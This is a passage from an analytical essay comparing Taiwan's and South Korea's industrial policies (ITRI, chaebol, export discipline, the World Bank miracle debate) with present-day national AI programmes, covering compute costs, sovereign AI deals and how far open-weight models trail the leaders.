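ITRI received its money directly from the executive, without needing the legislature's approval. Cherif and colleagues think this mattered because ITRI gave away valuable research, which politicians might otherwise have steered to their supporters. This funding also protected the chip programme from the ruling Kuomintang. In the 1980s much of the party elite thought semiconductors were a waste of money, and the programme survived only because Chiang Ching-kuo, by then president, backed it. ITRI concentrated decisions at the top to keep opponents out, and Chiang followed its progress himself.

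This independence therefore depended on one powerful supporter in an authoritarian state. Chiang died in 1988, and according to the National Research Council, the Kuomintang's monopoly on power ended in 1990. That year ITRI launched a programme to develop more advanced chips, with 0.35-micron features. The chairman of UMC, which had itself started with a free factory, objected that any company ITRI created from the programme would have an unfair advantage because the government would have subsidised its technology.

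Two accounts differ on who cut ITRI's funding. Asterisk reports that the economics ministry cancelled ITRI's guaranteed annual budget in 1993. The National Research Council, citing Fuller, reports that the legislature halved the budget in 1994, after critics complained that ITRI was helping industries that no longer needed it. Both cuts may have happened. Either way, ITRI lost its budget protection soon after Taiwan began to democratise, which is a warning to governments that hope to copy the funding arrangement in a democracy.

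Cherif and colleagues write that lobbying by the companies ITRI had created also ended its spin-off programme in the 1990s, and that this may have reduced the supply of new firms. Saying that the programme ended seems too strong, since the National Research Council counted 162 formal spin-offs by early 2012, with about two dozen more under consideration. But ITRI did stop creating large chipmakers that could threaten the established ones.

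The firms had a reasonable argument as well as a selfish one. No Taiwanese company could have developed advanced chips in the 1970s, but several could by 1990, and Asterisk counts it as a success when a laboratory is overtaken by companies it created. Earlier, ITRI had kept existing firms on its side by inviting them to invest in UMC and TSMC, so that they shared in the profits. It also sold them services. From 1979, for example, it copied photomasks, the templates used to print circuits on silicon, for firms that would otherwise have had to send them abroad at high cost. The firms' support lasted only while ITRI could do something they could not do for themselves.

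### Korea's route into memory chips

Korea entered the industry through existing companies. Its 1981 semiconductor plan offered subsidised credit, exclusive licences and protection from imports to a few chaebol, above all Samsung, according to K-Developedia's *From Policy to Power*. The chaebol concentrated on DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers. Buyers can switch between makers of a standard chip, so a new producer has to build huge plants quickly and survive when prices collapse. A large group can pay for this out of its other businesses, which small firms like Taiwan's could not do.

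Korea also used public research. In 1986 the government brought Samsung, Hyundai and Goldstar (now LG) into a consortium to develop a four-megabit memory chip, and a public electronics institute coordinated the work. The three companies already had money, factories and engineers, so the consortium let them share the cost of the next generation of chips. In 1970s Taiwan, ITRI had to train the engineers and build the first factory before there were companies to share costs with. Both governments combined public research with public money. The clearest difference is that Korea strengthened existing business groups while Taiwan created new companies.

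The choice may have depended less on policy than on the firms each country already had. In *Follow, Lead, or Override the Market*, a master's thesis on the decades before the chip programmes, Valdés Benavides (2020) argues that governments with close ties to a few large groups tend to support those groups' own plans. Governments that face many small, distant firms more often push them into new activities or set up public enterprises. Korea and Taiwan fit the pattern, and their incomes rose along similar paths. Two countries can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that a government should look at its firms before choosing a model to copy.

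### How far AI policy resembles ITRI

Many governments now fund public AI institutes, and some, including India's, offer researchers and start-ups shared computing power. Taiwan's government does both. In May 2025 Nvidia announced that it would build a supercomputer in Taiwan with the government and the electronics maker Foxconn. The plan was for 10,000 advanced processors, and the science council was to buy time on the machine for Taiwanese researchers and companies. The council also funds TAIDE, a set of language models for Taiwan's traditional Chinese, adapted from Meta's open-weight Llama models. That year the cabinet also adopted ten AI infrastructure projects, with silicon photonics (chips that send data as light), quantum computing and robotics as its chosen technologies.

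Shared computing resembles ITRI's photomask service more than the founding of TSMC, because it spreads the cost of equipment that a small firm could not afford. But Asterisk's case for giving away knowledge applies less well to computing time, which is closer to money. A start-up with free processors saves on its bills even if it learns nothing, so the government again has to decide who deserves support and when to stop. Training people was the most valuable thing ITRI did, and a computing centre does not do that by itself.

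A public institute that trained AI engineers and expected them to leave for local firms would copy ITRI more closely. Keeping them in the country would be harder than training them. Most of the students Taiwan sent abroad in ITRI's early years stayed in the United States for decades, although some later helped link Silicon Valley with Hsinchu. The government drew others home with good housing and a bilingual school. ITRI also had conscripts, whom few countries could now supply.

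TAIDE starts from borrowed technology, as the RCA project did, and on a similarly modest scale. But an open-weight model does not come with a year's training in the developer's own offices, and every other country can use it too. A laboratory that adapts such models also risks falling behind, the problem Chang described. ITRI lost a generation and a half in twelve years, and AI developers replace their models far more often than chipmakers then replaced their processes. ITRI dealt with the problem by handing its work to companies early and bringing in a foreign partner with newer technology. Philips agreed to be that partner when TSMC threatened none of its main businesses, but a leading AI developer has less reason to help a national rival.

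Taiwan's plans for photonics and robotics therefore look closer to its original chip programme than its language models do. Its manufacturers can sell such products abroad, where buyers can test them. For countries without Taiwan's factories, the nearest equivalent of contract chipmaking may be renting data centres to foreign AI developers, who compare price and reliability before they sign. But success there depends more on cheap electricity and access to imported processors than on anything a public laboratory could teach.

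## The case that the miracle had other causes

Those who credit export discipline and those who credit public laboratories agree that industrial policy did much to make South Korea and Taiwan rich. Some sceptics think it did far less, and that stable prices, heavy investment and a realistic exchange rate explain most of the growth. Others accept that the policies worked, but only alongside war, American help and authoritarian rule, conditions that no government can simply adopt.

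### The World Bank's reading

The World Bank's 1993 study covered eight fast-growing Asian economies, from Japan to Indonesia. It attributed their success mainly to sound basics, such as low inflation, high investment, good schools and policies that spread the gains widely. It also credited an "export push" of cheap credit and easy access to imported materials for firms that sold abroad. John Page, who led the study, concluded that this general support for exports did more for productivity than support for selected industries. The study found that Korean productivity had grown fastest in textiles and clothing, which a poor country with plenty of labour might have developed anyway. It judged Korea's heavy and chemical industry (HCI) drive largely ineffective.

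Birdsall headed the World Bank's research department when the Japanese government offered to help pay for the study. In *The World Bank's East Asian Miracle* (2025), she suspects that Japan wanted the Bank to take industrial policy more seriously. She recalls that the Bank's vice-president for East Asia objected to the word "strategic" in the proposed subtitle, presumably because it suggested a large role for government. Staff who dealt with the region were resisting Indonesia's plan to build aircraft and worried that the book would undermine them. Wade called the outcome "paradigm maintenance". The economist Dani Rodrik complained that the book described extensive intervention and then gave most of the credit to markets.

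These pressures may explain the study's cautious tone, but they do not show that its conclusions were wrong. Wade's objection to its method is more serious. He thinks each measure should be judged by whether it achieved its purpose, not by productivity growth in the supported industry. For example, Taiwan's officials quietly pressed foreign firms to buy parts from local suppliers, and one can check whether the firms did so.

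Birdsall herself thinks the study relied too much on free-market explanations, and that the global success of Hyundai and Samsung has made its conclusion about heavy industry harder to defend. She also cites a recent estimate that the HCI drive succeeded. But she thinks the Bank was broadly right to warn other countries about industrial policy, because it needs stable public finances and officials who can resist lobbying, and measures of governance show little improvement worldwide since then. Her reassessment therefore supports Korea's policies more than it supports other countries copying them.

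### More work or better work

According to Sarel's *Growth in East Asia* (1995), the average Korean in 1990 was at least 638 per cent richer than their parents had been in 1960, compared with 72 per cent for the average person outside Asia. The economist Alwyn Young argued that most of this growth came from using more labour and capital, and relatively little from using them better. Paul Krugman later popularised the argument, calling such growth "perspiration".

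Young (1994) found in *The Tyranny of Numbers* that output per person grew by nearly 7 per cent a year in both Korea and Taiwan between 1966 and 1990. In Korea, the share of the population in work rose from 27 to 36 per cent, mainly because families had fewer children and more women took jobs. Measured per worker instead of per person, Korean growth falls to 5.7 per cent a year. Leaving out agriculture, which workers were abandoning for more productive jobs, reduces it to 5 per cent. The share of working Koreans who had been to secondary school also rose, from about a quarter in 1966 to three-quarters in 1990. Investment rose from about 5 per cent of national output in the early 1950s to almost 40 per cent in 1991.

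Young then subtracted the growth that the extra schooling and capital should have produced. Economists call the remainder total factor productivity growth and use it as a rough measure of how much more efficiently a country uses its resources. Young found that this remainder was well within the range that rich countries and Latin America had achieved over similarly long periods.

How much of the growth capital explains depends heavily on how much output one expects from extra capital. In a hypothetical economy, output per worker grows by 5 per cent a year and capital per worker by 9 per cent. If each 1 per cent of extra capital adds 0.4 per cent to output, capital accounts for 3.6 percentage points of the growth and everything else for 1.4. If it adds only 0.18 per cent, capital accounts for 1.6 points and everything else for 3.4, which would be an exceptional gain in efficiency.

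Page obtained almost exactly these two weights, 0.399 from high-income economies alone and 0.178 from 87 economies at all income levels. The second is so low partly because its sample includes thirteen developing economies where output per worker fell despite continued investment. Countries that wasted their capital are a poor guide to what capital could do in Korea, so the higher weight seems better, and Young's conclusion is probably closer to the truth.

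That weakens the claim that policy made Korean firms unusually efficient. But Young's method does not explain why investment rose, and policy may have been one of the reasons. Page notes that defenders of the Korean and Japanese governments credit them with raising investment by sharing private firms' risk. He also points out that the Soviet Union and eastern Europe invested at similarly high rates with very different results. East Asia's governments therefore deserve some credit if their policies raised investment and kept it reasonably productive, even if those policies did not make firms unusually efficient.

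Hong Kong is the best example for those who think industrial policy was unnecessary. Its government mostly left business alone, though it built a lot of public housing, which helped keep labour costs down. On Young's figures, output per person there grew by 5.7 per cent a year from 1966 to 1991, about one percentage point slower than in Korea and Taiwan. At those rates, output per person would grow about fourfold in 24 years in Hong Kong and about fivefold in Korea. However, Hong Kong was a trading port with almost no farmers, so its experience may not show what Korea could have done with the same policies.

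### What started the export boom

Korea's export targets and cheap loans date mostly from 1964 and 1965. The economist Jungho Yoo argues in *Korea's Rapid Export Expansion in the 1960s* (2017) that the export boom began in 1961, when a short-lived elected government reformed the exchange rate.

Korea had several exchange rates for the dollar before its 1961 reform. In 1960 the official rate was mostly 65 won, but an exporter could sell dollars earned in Japan to an importer for about 142 won and dollars earned elsewhere for about 128. A manufacturer who had never exported would have struggled to work out whether a foreign order was worth taking. In February 1961 the government replaced these rates with a single rate of 130 won. Established exporters earned about as much as before, but newcomers could now easily compare foreign prices with their costs. Companies began to export clothing, footwear,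 umbrellas and wigs, which Korea had hardly sold abroad before. Clothing exports rose from $2,000 in 1961 to $213.6 million in 1970.

Government incentives can't easily explain the timing of South Korea's export boom, because subsidies came to less than 5 per cent of exporters' earnings in 1961 and those earnings were falling in real terms. The military government that took power that May did not expect a boom in manufactured exports. Its first five-year plan assumed that food and raw materials would make up about two-thirds of exports in 1966. It did not raise the planned share of manufactures from 16 to 38 per cent until February 1964, after manufactured exports had soared.

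The export totals fit this account fairly well. Exports grew by about 43 per cent a year from 1961 to 1964 and about 40 per cent a year from 1964 to 1970, so the export drive did not speed up their growth. The drive may still have mattered, because growth of 40 per cent is much harder to sustain on exports of several hundred million dollars than on $41 million.

Yoo concedes that he has no testimony from exporters who discovered their opportunity in 1961. Subsidies also became important sooner than his account suggests. By 1963 inflation had made the won overvalued again, and exporters had the right to import scarce goods, which they could resell at a large profit. The American scholars David Cole and Princeton Lyman thought these import rights and other subsidies kept exports growing. The exchange-rate reform may therefore have started the boom, and subsidies may have sustained it until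 the next devaluation.

Yoo thinks later export incentives mainly offset Korea's import barriers, which made selling at home more profitable than exporting. He cites an estimate that in 1968 the incentives to export and to sell at home were about equal. If he is right, a government with lower import barriers would need smaller export subsidies.

### American pressure

The United States influenced Korea's exchange rate policy. *From Hermit Kingdom to Miracle on the Han* (Irwin 2021) explains that Korean governments in the 1950s wanted an overvalued won because Korea advanced won to American forces and was repaid in dollars at the official rate, so a stronger won brought in more dollars. Overvaluation also let officials reward supporters with cheap dollars for imports. The United States wanted a devaluation, and in 1960 it offered the new elected government $35 million in aid if it devalued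 and made other reforms. The government was willing, mainly because it saw cheap dollars as a source of corruption.

Park's military government was much less willing. It wanted to build heavy industry, but the United States at first refused to finance a steel mill and blocked a possible West German loan for it. The government spent heavily, inflation reached almost 30 per cent in 1963, and poor harvests left the country short of food. American officials held back economic aid and food shipments to force a change of policy. The government gave in and devalued in May 1964, in return for a promise of $30 million and 250,000 tons of wheat.

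This pressure explains the timing of the devaluation better than it explains what Korea did afterwards. Irwin also credits the officials whom Park appointed that month, several of whom had worked in Japan and wanted to copy its export success. The American advisers had hoped Korea would earn enough to pay for its imports, but they had not proposed building the whole economy around exports. The monthly meetings and export targets were largely Korean ideas. The United States encouraged exports in many other developing countries too, with uneven results.

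### Why business cooperated

Advocates of discipline usually trace the Korean government's power over firms to its control of the banks. Chibber (1999), in *Building a Developmental State*, accepts that the government could punish individual firms by withholding loans, but doubts that it could have forced business as a whole to start exporting. If most firms had expected to lose money abroad, they would have stopped investing, and threatening to withhold loans would have had little effect because they would not have wanted to borrow.

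He supports this with the events of 1961. The new military government arrested leading businessmen for making illicit fortunes, but investment stalled, and within weeks it had released all but three of them. They never paid most of their fines. That autumn the American ambassador believed the biggest business groups were refusing to invest until the government treated them better.

Chibber argues that exporting appealed to Korean firms because Japanese companies gave them a way into the American market. Wages were rising in Japan and American industry was complaining about Japanese imports, so Japanese firms moved light manufacturing to Korea. Japanese trading companies also supplied Korean factories with materials and credit, and found American buyers for their goods. Exporting therefore promised high profits, but Korean firms still needed the government's help to compete. The threat to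 withdraw that help became powerful only once exporting was attractive. On this view, the Korean government gained much of its power to discipline firms from the export drive, whereas most accounts assume that it had the power first.

Chibber says the change of strategy met very little opposition. Irwin reports that large business groups opposed the 1964 devaluation because they profited from import controls, but that officials largely ignored them. He also describes the export drive as relatively uncontroversial. Both accounts can be true if firms fought to keep their old privileges but welcomed the new ones. Either way, a government that puts conditions on its subsidies needs firms with a good reason to accept them. Korean firms had that reason because they could reach the American market through Japan, an opening that firms in almost no other country except Taiwan had.

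### American war orders

The United States was also a large direct customer. In 1966 Park agreed to send more troops to Vietnam in return for further aid and American purchases of uniforms, boots, cement and other supplies from Korean companies. *Geopolitics and Export Miracles* (Barteska, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that these orders came to $766 million between 1966 and 1974, and reached 2.9 per cent of Korea's national output in 1968. Hyundai earned 77 per cent of its profits from military contracts between 1963 and 1966.

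Barteska and colleagues compared how firms' exports changed after their first American contract with changes at other firms. Winning a contract made a firm 46 percentage points more likely to export and roughly tripled the value of its exports. Winners also sold more to countries that had nothing to do with the war. By this estimate, the contracts accounted for about 26 per cent of all Korean exports in 1968 and 20 per cent in 1973.

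Firms that won contracts may have been stronger to begin with, because Korean officials often obtained confidential information about the bidding and arranged which firm would win. Barteska and colleagues checked this against the export targets that firms and the government had agreed a year earlier. In the year a firm won its first contract, its exports rose but its target did not, which suggests that nobody had expected the increase. But the government may also have given the winners extra loans, so the estimate probably combines the effect of American orders with that of Korean support. Firms that won contracts in the 1960s also gained more from the later HCI drive.

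The United States also gave Korea $12.6 billion in economic and military aid between 1946 and 1978, and Taiwan $5.6 billion. All of Africa received $6.9 billion in economic aid. That figure slightly understates Africa's share because it leaves out military aid, but the gap is still large given that Korea and Taiwan had a small fraction of Africa's population. Aid and orders were not enough by themselves, however, since Thailand and the Philippines also received large American orders during the Vietnam War and did not build comparable industries.

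### Systemic vulnerability

*Systemic Vulnerability and the Origins of Developmental States* (Doner, Ritchie and Slater, 2005) tries to explain why some governments used such opportunities better than others. It argues that rulers build capable bureaucracies only when three pressures together leave them little choice: an outside enemy threatens the country, ordinary people are discontented enough to threaten the government, and the country has no easy source of money, such as oil, to pay for defence and keep people content. Rulers in this position, which the paper calls "systemic vulnerability", have to make the whole economy more productive, and that takes officials who can plan, monitor firms and keep promises.

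South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore faced all three pressures after the Second World War. Their governments kept public support through rural development and education, and later had to move into more advanced exports because cutting wages would have been politically dangerous. Doner, Ritchie and Slater think Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines never faced comparable pressure, so their rulers could stay in power without developmental-state institutions.

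One objection to the theory is that Korea in the 1950s was poor and under threat from the North, yet its government was corrupt and achieved little. The theory can account for this, because American aid then paid for about 70 per cent of Korea's imports and so relieved the shortage of money. Rhee had reason to keep the economy weak so that the aid would continue. The United States began to cut its aid after 1957, and Korea's government became serious about exports within a few years. Still, the theory rests on seven countries, and all the pressures were present in the three successes, so we can't tell from them whether two of the pressures would have been enough.

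Fear of attack shaped Korea's heavy industry. Hyung-A Kim, who edited *Reassessing the Park Chung Hee Era, 1961-1979* (2011) with Clark Sorensen, traces the heavy and chemical industry (HCI) drive to January 1968, when North Korean commandos tried to assassinate Park. The United States refused to support retaliation, and the following year President Nixon decided to withdraw 20,000 American troops from Korea. Park wanted factories that could arm a reserve force of 2.5 million. Oh Won-chul suggested that the chaebol could make weapons parts separately, alongside civilian goods, and Park put him in charge of the programme.

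Park also had powers that few elected leaders have. In October 1972 he introduced a new constitution that gave him almost complete control over unions, students and business, and he launched the HCI drive three months later. The World Bank's study found that governments across the region discouraged industry-wide unions and resisted minimum wages to keep exports cheap. Yet Park's earlier export drive began after he narrowly won a 1963 election that the United States had pressed him to hold. The election had irregularities, but Korea's export policies owed less to dictatorship than its heavy industry did.

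Land reform and schooling would, in principle, be easier for a democracy to copy. Korea and Taiwan broke up large estates with American support and concentrated education spending on primary and secondary schools. Rodrik argues that the resulting equality and education gave them an unusually good start by 1960. In the Philippines, however, landlords found ways to keep their land.

Taiwan's success counts against any explanation that depends on one policy. Its government used different tools from Korea's, yet output per person grew at almost the same rate. Both countries had a hostile neighbour, American aid, land reform, good schools and an authoritarian government, so their shared circumstances look more important than the tools. But rulers elsewhere wasted some of the same advantages, so good policy was probably still necessary.

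### Which of these conditions exist today

Korea's export methods would be harder to use today. Birdsall points out that subsidised export credit would break World Trade Organization rules. She still thinks export-oriented policy could help some countries with capable governments, but most countries will find it hard to expand manufactured exports, because machines now do much of the work that cheap labour used to do and China already supplies many markets.

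Tariffs also make exports a less reliable test of a firm's quality. In 2025 the United States raised tariffs on nearly all its trading partners, including South Korea, Taiwan and Japan. A good firm may now lose orders to a weaker one because its government has quarrelled with Washington. Korean carmakers gained this way in the 1980s, but as such cases become more common, a government that judges firms by their exports will find them harder to allow for.

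Export controls give the United States influence similar to what it once had through aid. Since 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. A country that depends on American processors has to consider what Washington will permit, much as Park had to when he needed American wheat. In the 1960s the United States used aid to push Korea to export goods that American shoppers bought. Today it has less reason to help allies develop AI models that compete with those of its own companies.

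Elected governments also have to defend their spending every year, as the cuts to ITRI's budget in the 1990s showed. But if Doner, Ritchie and Slater are right, democracy need not stop a government from building capable institutions, and may encourage it to when elections make leaders fear for their jobs. An AI programme that takes ten years to show results would need to give voters some benefit sooner, as Korean and Taiwanese families got from land and schools.

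Fear of falling behind in a dangerous world, which Buzna emphasises, is the one condition that many governments clearly share with Park. But according to the theory of systemic vulnerability, fear improves government only when money is also short. Saudi Arabia has oil revenue, and most other governments that are spending heavily on AI can borrow. They can afford to support a national model that nobody abroad will buy, while Korea in 1964 needed dollars to feed its people. Fear may also make a failing project harder to stop, because officials can argue that the country needs it for defence. When Park's planners could not find foreign loans for the factories he wanted in 1971, he kept the plan and turned to the chaebol to carry it out.

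## The case that AI is a different kind of target

The kinds of factories Park wanted in 1971 already existed in Japan, Europe and the United States. His planners knew that a blast furnace would make steel. They had to find the money, find someone to teach Koreans to run one, and then see whether the steel could sell at the world price. Economists call this catch-up growth. At the frontier, nobody has yet made the product, so there is no working plant to copy and no established price to meet. Some critics therefore think the East Asian method works only for countries that are behind, and that a government using it to build leading AI models will waste its money.

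### The bet on biotechnology

South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore have tried to move to the technological frontier before. In the 1990s they were losing factories to China and South-East Asia, and they hoped biotechnology would replace the lost industry. The political scientist Joseph Wong made more than twenty research trips to the three countries for *Betting on Biotech* (2011). He concluded that the developmental state had retreated, though when he began in 2002 he had expected to describe how it had adapted to science-based industry.

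The three governments together spent billions of dollars. Taiwan's president named biotechnology a future pillar of the economy, and Korea announced that it would be one of the world's top seven producers by 2010. Singapore had started earlier, with a state-funded Institute of Molecular and Cell Biology in 1987. *Science Star over Asia*, an essay on the region's research, says that the institute recruited 300 scientists within ten years and that a dozen more institutes followed. After the 1997 Asian financial crisis, Singapore built Biopolis, a complex that put public agencies, laboratories and private companies side by side. *Assembling the Healthopolis*, a study of similar ambitions in Manchester, recounts that Singapore attracted foreign firms with financial incentives, strong patent protection and favourable rules for medical research.

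Wong explains the disappointing results by distinguishing risk from what he calls "primary uncertainty". When Taiwan entered semiconductors, engineers knew how to make chips, but nobody knew whether a Taiwanese firm could make them at a competitive price. Subsidies and protection could reduce that risk by giving a firm time to improve. In biotechnology, neither the officials nor their scientific advisers knew which lines of research would lead to a working drug.

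Suppose a government puts $20 million into each of ten experimental drugs. If each has a one-in-ten chance of success, all ten will fail about 35 per cent of the time, even though the programme was sensible. If the true chance is one in a hundred, all ten will fail about 90 per cent of the time. Officials who see ten failures can't easily tell which kind of programme they were running, and under primary uncertainty nobody could have known the odds beforehand. Export discipline doesn't help either, because a company with a drug in trials may have nothing to export for years.

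Voters may not wait that long. In a 2012 essay about the book, Wong recalls giving a talk in Taiwan soon after the government put about $20 million into a start-up with one promising drug. Someone in the audience asked how many jobs the start-up would create. Wong guessed fifteen, and had no convincing answer when the questioner asked how that could justify the money.

By the time Wong finished his research, the biotechnology industry had grown slowly and most of its earnings came from low-value work. The governments had largely stopped trying to pick winners and were funding long shots instead. A Taiwanese colleague told him in 2010 that biotechnology was one of the island's biggest industrial failures, though Wong would not put it so starkly.

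Korea has done better since then, mostly by returning to catch-up. Samsung Biologics, founded in the year Wong's book came out, makes drugs for other companies, much as TSMC does with chips. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Biologics Marks 14th Anniversary* describes it as the largest company of its kind, with a capacity of 784,000 litres. Korean firms also make biosimilars, close copies of biological drugs already on the market. Korea's regulator approved its first, from the Korean company Celltrion, in 2012 and a record 18 in 2024, according to the trade publication BioWorld's *Samsung Biologics Co. Ltd*. In both businesses someone else has already discovered the drug, and a buyer can compare the product with an existing one.

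### The cost of leading in AI

Developers of leading AI models also devote most of their effort to finding out what works. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for work such as experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. A country that bought a foreign steel mill got the results of earlier experiments with the design. Nobody sells the equivalent for next year's AI models, and a company that had it would want to keep it to itself.

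Biotechnology is an imperfect comparison, because developers can test a new AI model in weeks, while a drug takes years of trials. AI officials can therefore more easily tell when a project has failed, but they must judge it against a standard that keeps rising. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was a leading model in June 2026. By December Anthropic had replaced it twice, and Fable 5.2 led the index that the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka uses to compare models. Korea's national model project, announced in 2025, first aimed for 95 per cent of the leading models' performance and has since revised that target.

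The sums involved are also hard for governments to match.

| Spender | What the money covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Largest cloud companies | AI capital spending, 2026 (forecast) | nearly $700 billion |
| OpenAI | Computing, 2026 (commitment) | about $50 billion |
| Anthropic | Computing and infrastructure, July to September 2026 | nearly $10 billion |
| India | National AI mission, in total | about $1.14 billion |
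| South Korea | National model project, in total | about $350 million |
| Z.ai (China) | Research computing, year to June 2025 | $216 million |
| MiniMax (China) | Research computing, year to September 2025 | $141 million |

The cloud companies' total comes from Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), and the Korean budget comes from *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026). The research group Epoch AI published the figures for OpenAI in *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, for Anthropic in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026), and for the two Chinese firms in Denain and Wu.

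At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends the equivalent of India's whole mission in about eleven days. That overstates the gap in research spending, because Anthropic's figure includes the computers that serve its customers, but those customers also fund its spending. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports revenue of $16.8 billion that quarter and future computing commitments of roughly $800 billion. A national programme with few customers has to ask taxpayers for each round of spending.

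Costs are still rising. The most expensive training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, so the budget for India's mission would pay for about 3 per cent of one.

### Buying chips to gain independence

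The usual first step towards sovereign AI is to buy foreign AI chips. *Sovereign AI* notes that American firms design most advanced AI chips and that factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them. A country that trains its own model on imported chips relies less on a foreign model developer and more on a foreign chip designer and its government.

Companies now sell governments "sovereign" data centres, cloud services and language models. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey et al., 2026) compares this with the Middle Eastern oil industry before nationalisation, when concession agreements gave American and British companies exclusive rights to oil-producing land. A state could be sovereign in law while foreigners controlled its main resource. Yew and colleagues worry that the companies selling sovereign AI will decide what sovereignty means. They reproduce a world map that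 Nvidia showed investors in 2024 to illustrate its part in national AI projects, beside a 1942 map by the oil company Esso that presented oil as the key to winning the war.

They concede that the comparison is imperfect. Oil companies bought a resource from the host country, whereas AI companies say they are supplying one. Oil also exists only in certain places, while a country can in principle build data centres anywhere. Their recommendation to measure how much technology a deal transfers is stronger. Taiwan's licence from RCA came with training, whereas when a government buys processors, its engineers don't learn how to make the next ones.

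South Korea shows how far money can reduce this dependence. In July 2026 the country announced plans for $919 billion of data centres, with 18.4 gigawatts of capacity by 2035, mostly built by private groups. Kan and colleagues think Korea can provide the land, power and buildings. But its AI chip designers, Rebellions and FuriosaAI, remain well behind Nvidia in software and in the number of chips in use. Nvidia has reason to encourage national programmes, since they give it customers besides the few American companies that buy most of its chips and are designing replacements. Much of the Korean capacity will probably serve OpenAI or Anthropic.

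Even so, some kinds of dependence are safer than others. A foreign company or government can cut off access to a model overnight. Kan and colleagues note that the US government temporarily banned Fable 5. Processors already in a country's data centres keep working if supplies stop, though they gradually become outdated. Korea's earlier industries also depended on foreign technology, but Hyundai used Mitsubishi's engine technology only until it could design its own engines. Few AI programmes plan to replace imported chips, and those that do face the much harder task of competing with Nvidia.

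### How close followers can get

The best evidence against the frontier argument comes from China's open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

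Other measures give slightly longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the average at about four months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity, where China's GLM-5.3 leads the open-weight models. Raschka adds that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the true gap may be wider. But a few months is still a small gap for companies that spend so much less.

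Followers save money because leaders' discoveries leak. Denain and Wu list several routes, including published papers, rumours, and distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. If followers can skip experiments, a larger share of their research computing should go on final training runs. That share was 23 per cent at MiniMax, compared with 12 per cent at Z.ai and 10 per cent at OpenAI. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error. Much of MiniMax's higher share also comes from one video model.

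In the periods Denain and Wu studied, each Chinese company spent less than a twentieth of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. India's mission budget would cover five years of Z.ai's spending at that rate. The cheapest example is Motif, a Korean start-up with fewer than thirty employees, which spent about $15 million on computing to develop Motif 3, including its experiments. In September 2026 Kan and colleagues rated Motif 3 the best open-weight model from outside China.

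So a country can tolerate being a few months behind, but it can't count on closing the gap. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release in November 2026. By 3 December, Kimi's lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. A follower therefore has to pay for a new model every few months. If the cost doubled each year, a programme that cost $200 million in its first year would need $3.2 billion in its fifth. Motif's experience suggests that followers may escape such increases, at least while leaders' methods keep spreading. Kan and colleagues think OpenAI and Anthropic may eventually stop selling outside access to their most capable models, which would make distillation much harder.

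A small gap in ability can also come with a large gap in earnings. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. This is partly because they charge less and give away models that others can run. That may suit a government that mainly wants its hospitals and factories to use good AI cheaply, though downloading a Chinese or American model may be enough for that. It suits a government less if it expects the programme to pay for itself, as Korea's exporters eventually did.

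### The state's part in China's success

The Chinese state's record of picking AI companies matters to governments that cite China as a model. In 2017 the science ministry chose Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech company iFlytek to lead national work in different fields of AI. Alibaba has since become a major developer of open-weight models, but none of the four made the models that now lead Raschka's and Barry's rankings. Those came from Moonshot, founded in 2023 with private backing, and Z.ai, which grew out of Tsinghua University. DeepSeek, whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in 2025, belongs to the founder of a hedge fund. Chinese planners therefore did no better at picking these winners than Japanese planners did with Honda.

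The companies' accounts also suggest that customers had more influence than planners. Z.ai and MiniMax raised money on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and both relied mainly on rented computing power for research. MiniMax put an estimated 40 per cent of its final-training spending into a version of Hailuo, a video model family that brought in a third of its revenue. But such accounts don't show whether a subsidy made the rented computing power cheaper.

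The Chinese state helped in less direct ways. It paid for the universities that trained most of these engineers, and city governments invested in Z.ai. It also blocks ChatGPT, which gives Chinese chatbots a home market without their strongest American rivals. That resembles the protection Korea gave its carmakers, although there is little sign that developers had to meet export targets in return. Competition among the Chinese companies probably put some of the same pressure on them, and so did releasing models openly, because programmers abroad can test them and switch to a better one. The state has been more directive in chips, where it runs a large investment fund, but model developers still depend on foreign chip technology. Denain and Wu base their cost estimates for both Chinese firms on the H800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules.

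### Why chip plants are closer to the old model

Chipmaking fits the East Asian method better than building AI models does. *Managing technological sovereignty*, a review of research on semiconductor policy, finds that scholars commonly use the developmental state to explain the region's chip industry. It adds that private firms sometimes took the lead. The chip cluster at Suwon in South Korea, for example, began more as Samsung's project than the government's, though strong state support followed.

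A country that builds its first chip plant today can still hire experienced engineers, buy proven equipment and license a process that already works elsewhere. Officials can count the plant's usable chips and compare the figure with an established plant's, as ITRI did with RCA. Chip technology advances too, but a plant several generations behind can still find buyers, because cars and household appliances don't need the newest chips.

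This route is open mainly to countries that are still behind. TSMC now leads the world in contract chipmaking, and Samsung and SK Hynix are among the leaders in memory, so Taiwan and South Korea no longer have a foreign plant to copy when they decide what to build next.

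## Did Korea's industrial policy cause its growth?

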